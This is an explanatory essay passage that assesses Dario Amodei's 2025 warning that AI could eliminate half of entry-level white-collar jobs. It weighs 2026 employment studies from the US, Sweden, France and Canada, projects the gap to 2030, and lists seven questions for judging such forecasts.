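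The argument depends most on the second part. If people remain the bottleneck, even very fast progress in the laboratory reaches the economy slowly, as when programmers wrote far more code but released only somewhat more software. If the delay between a new ability and its effect on output shrank from one generation of AI to the next, that would be a good sign that the critics of "normal technology" are right.

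### Half of all entry-level jobs

In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent in the next one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). The warning is unusually specific because it gives two quantities and a period, from May 2026 to May 2030.

Amodei also said only that this "could" happen, and he gave no probability. Some people who repeated the claim dropped the "could," much as "ten years' growth in three months" changed as people passed it on in 2020. Shumer wrote that Amodei had predicted AI "will eliminate" half of these jobs. Amodei's own reasoning was closer to that of Tobi Lütke, who expanded Shopify because a permanent leap in online shopping was possible. Amodei told skeptics to ask themselves, "what if they're right?" That possibility can be a good reason to prepare even if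 the event is unlikely.

Amodei's position has also moved. In May, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that he now suggested that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people will spend all their time on the remaining 10 percent and produce about ten times as much. In June he again warned of lasting job losses, which he said might be an intrinsic property of the technology. Anyone scoring his predictions should use the 2025 version, because it has numbers.

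Scoring the claim requires deciding which jobs count and what to compare them with. The most suitable data are in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They use payroll records from ADP, which handles wages for American firms. Their sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million workers. They sort occupations into five equal groups by exposure, meaning how many of a job's tasks a language model could in principle take over or speed up. Workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups are a reasonable stand-in for entry-level white-collar staff, though this leaves out people who start such careers later.

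The same records show that the two parts of Amodei's warning, the loss of half of entry-level jobs and unemployment of 10 to 20 percent, don't fit together well. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the most exposed jobs. If half of those jobs vanished and nobody who lost one found another, unemployment would rise by less than three points, from 4.2 percent in June 2026 to about 7 percent. Reaching 10 to 20 percent would require many older workers to lose their jobs too, or a much wider meaning of "entry-level," so the two predictions need separate scores.

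### What the 2026 studies found

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in their sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), up from a gap of 15 percent in July 2025.

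Nearly all of this came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. That matches the start of the sequence Axios described, in which companies would stop opening new jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and only then replace workers with AI. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or grew where they mostly use it as an aid. Amodei deserves some credit for predicting the direction, but much of the gap had already opened when he spoke.

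The economists call their findings descriptive and say they can't establish how much of the gap AI caused. The biggest problem is that exposed occupations employ more graduates, and young graduates may be struggling for other reasons. In one version of the analysis, employment of young workers fell 18 points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. The difference shrank to 9 points after the economists allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, and to 8 when they also allowed for interest rates and remote work, which is small enough to be chance. But adjusting for graduates could hide a real effect, because AI may be best at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach.

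Other explanations are weaker. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the AI diagnosis is flawed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the groups diverged in some periods before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, but reply that exposed occupations were roughly back to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall was not just a return to normal. Controlling for interest rates alone did not change the 18-point difference.

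Remote work, the change from 2020 that lasted best, is a more surprising rival explanation for youth unemployment. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research suggesting that working from home weakens the incentive to hire young people. In the Stanford analysis, allowing for remote work reduced the gap from 18 points to 15, so remote work can explain a little of it but probably not most.

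The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys, and evidence from other countries is mixed. Swedish records of the whole workforce up to June 2025 show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs fell by 6.5 percent relative to less exposed jobs at the same employer, according to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*. The Stanford economists found a 13 percent fall up to about the same date, using a roughly similar comparison.

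*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But firms were also ending fewer contracts, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

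Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially cut hiring or raised departures, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The agency compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 percent in the jobs AI is most likely to replace. That is the reverse of the American pattern. But the Canadian group is much broader, and including teenagers who work in shops may hide a different trend among young programmers.

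The Canadian study also shows how much the starting date matters. The hiring rate in coding-heavy jobs was above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, when companies such as Shopify were hiring for a boom that didn't last. It fell to 2.5 percent in 2022 and 1.9 percent in 2026, so most of the drop came before ChatGPT existed. Measured only from 2022, the decline looks like an effect of AI. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, thinks people often mistake firms correcting their pandemic hiring for an effect of AI.

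The evidence on unemployment so far is against Amodei. McCrory, who works for him, found that workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI, had not fared worse than others. In July 2026 he wrote that he didn't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher in a year, "at least not because of AI." His forecast is more useful than Amodei's because it covers a shorter period. Both could be right, since Amodei's deadline is almost three years after McCrory's.

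### Scoring it in 2030

The easiest baseline is no change, which would leave the gap at 19 percent and unemployment near 4 percent. Extending the trend is harder because there are again several ways to do it. The gap grew by 4 points in the 11 months to June 2026, and 47 months remained until May 2030.

| Way of extending the gap for young workers | May 2030 |
|---|---|
| No further change | 19% |
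| Same number of points each month | 36% |
| Same percentage growth each month | 52% |
| Amodei's warning | 50% |

So the warning about jobs requires only four more years of steady percentage growth, not a sudden break. The result in that row is uncertain, because the figures of 15 and 19 percent are rounded, and the rounding alone could put it anywhere from about 39 to 69 percent. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the whole gap, and that a process that began with hiring will continue in the same way after firms have little entry-level hiring left to cut.

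A gap of around 50 percent by May 2030 that also appears in national surveys would be strong evidence for Amodei's warning. A gap of 25 to 40 percent would mean he was right about the direction but overestimated the size, as Gates did with office days. If the gap has shrunk, or disappears when researchers compare people with similar education, the warning will have failed. The scorer should also check the actual number of jobs, because about half of today's gap exists because less exposed occupations grew, and "wipe out" suggests that the exposed jobs themselves disappear.

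A rate of 10 percent would not be enough to prove him right about unemployment. The rate was higher than that in April 2020, when AI was not the cause, so people in jobs exposed to AI would also have to lose work faster than everyone else. A low rate would be weak evidence against the forecast for entry-level jobs, because young people who can't find office work may stay in college or take other jobs.

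Amodei spoke out partly to push the government to prepare, and he suggested a tax of perhaps 3 percent on AI companies' revenue. If Congress subsidized the hiring of young workers in 2028, a small gap in 2030 would not show that he was wrong in 2025.

In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Stanford economists say they will update the main results every month, so nobody will have to wait until 2030 for the data.

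### Questions to ask of any such claim

The cases suggest seven questions. Each would have led to the wrong answer in at least one case, so none is a pass-or-fail test.

1. What exactly will change, by how much, and by when? Amodei's warning can be scored and Shumer's "bigger than Covid" can't. It also helps to find the original wording, since "could" easily becomes "will." But precision isn't accuracy. Kearney and Levine gave exact numbers for births and were badly wrong, while Tim Cook's vague remark about some pandemic habits staying was right.

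2. What would have happened anyway? Online shopping seemed to have leaped ahead for good until one compared it with its old growth. The answer depends on the trend and the starting date, and for technology jobs the years just before ChatGPT are a poor starting point because of the pandemic hiring boom. A trend line also can't show a break before it happens, so it will always favor the people who predict no break.

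3. Will the cause go away? Most video appointments did when clinics reopened, and AI will not recede like a virus. But causes and effects can separate. Fear of infection faded and home working stayed, and a technology can keep improving for years while the way people work hardly changes.

4. What do the people who will decide expect to do? Employers' plans predicted home working better than workers' wishes or executives' visions did. They can still miss. The Atlanta Fed's managers were further off in January 2021 than in May 2020, and managers today may be planning for AI systems much weaker than those they will have in 2029.

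5. Is the forecast about a task or about a whole job? AI learned to read some scans about as well as radiologists, and hospitals went on hiring radiologists. People who apply this too confidently will be late to notice when the remaining tasks fall too. They would also have underestimated the AI companies' revenue, which grew faster than even enthusiasts expected.

6. Is the forecaster describing the world or their own week? Gates's year of video meetings told him little about engineers who travel to repair turbines, and Shumer's Monday may say equally little about accountants. Still, people close to a change do sometimes see it first. Amodei's forecast about AI-written code was far too early for most companies but, by his account, not for his own.

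7. What would it cost to prepare for nothing, and what would it cost to be unprepared? Shopify hired for a permanent boom and had to cut a tenth of its staff. Shumer's practical advice is much cheaper. He suggests building up some savings and spending an hour a day trying out AI, which over six months comes to about 180 hours. Someone who thinks he is probably wrong could sensibly do both. The danger is that a large enough imagined loss can justify almost any precaution, so the question works only for people who are willing to put a number on the chance.
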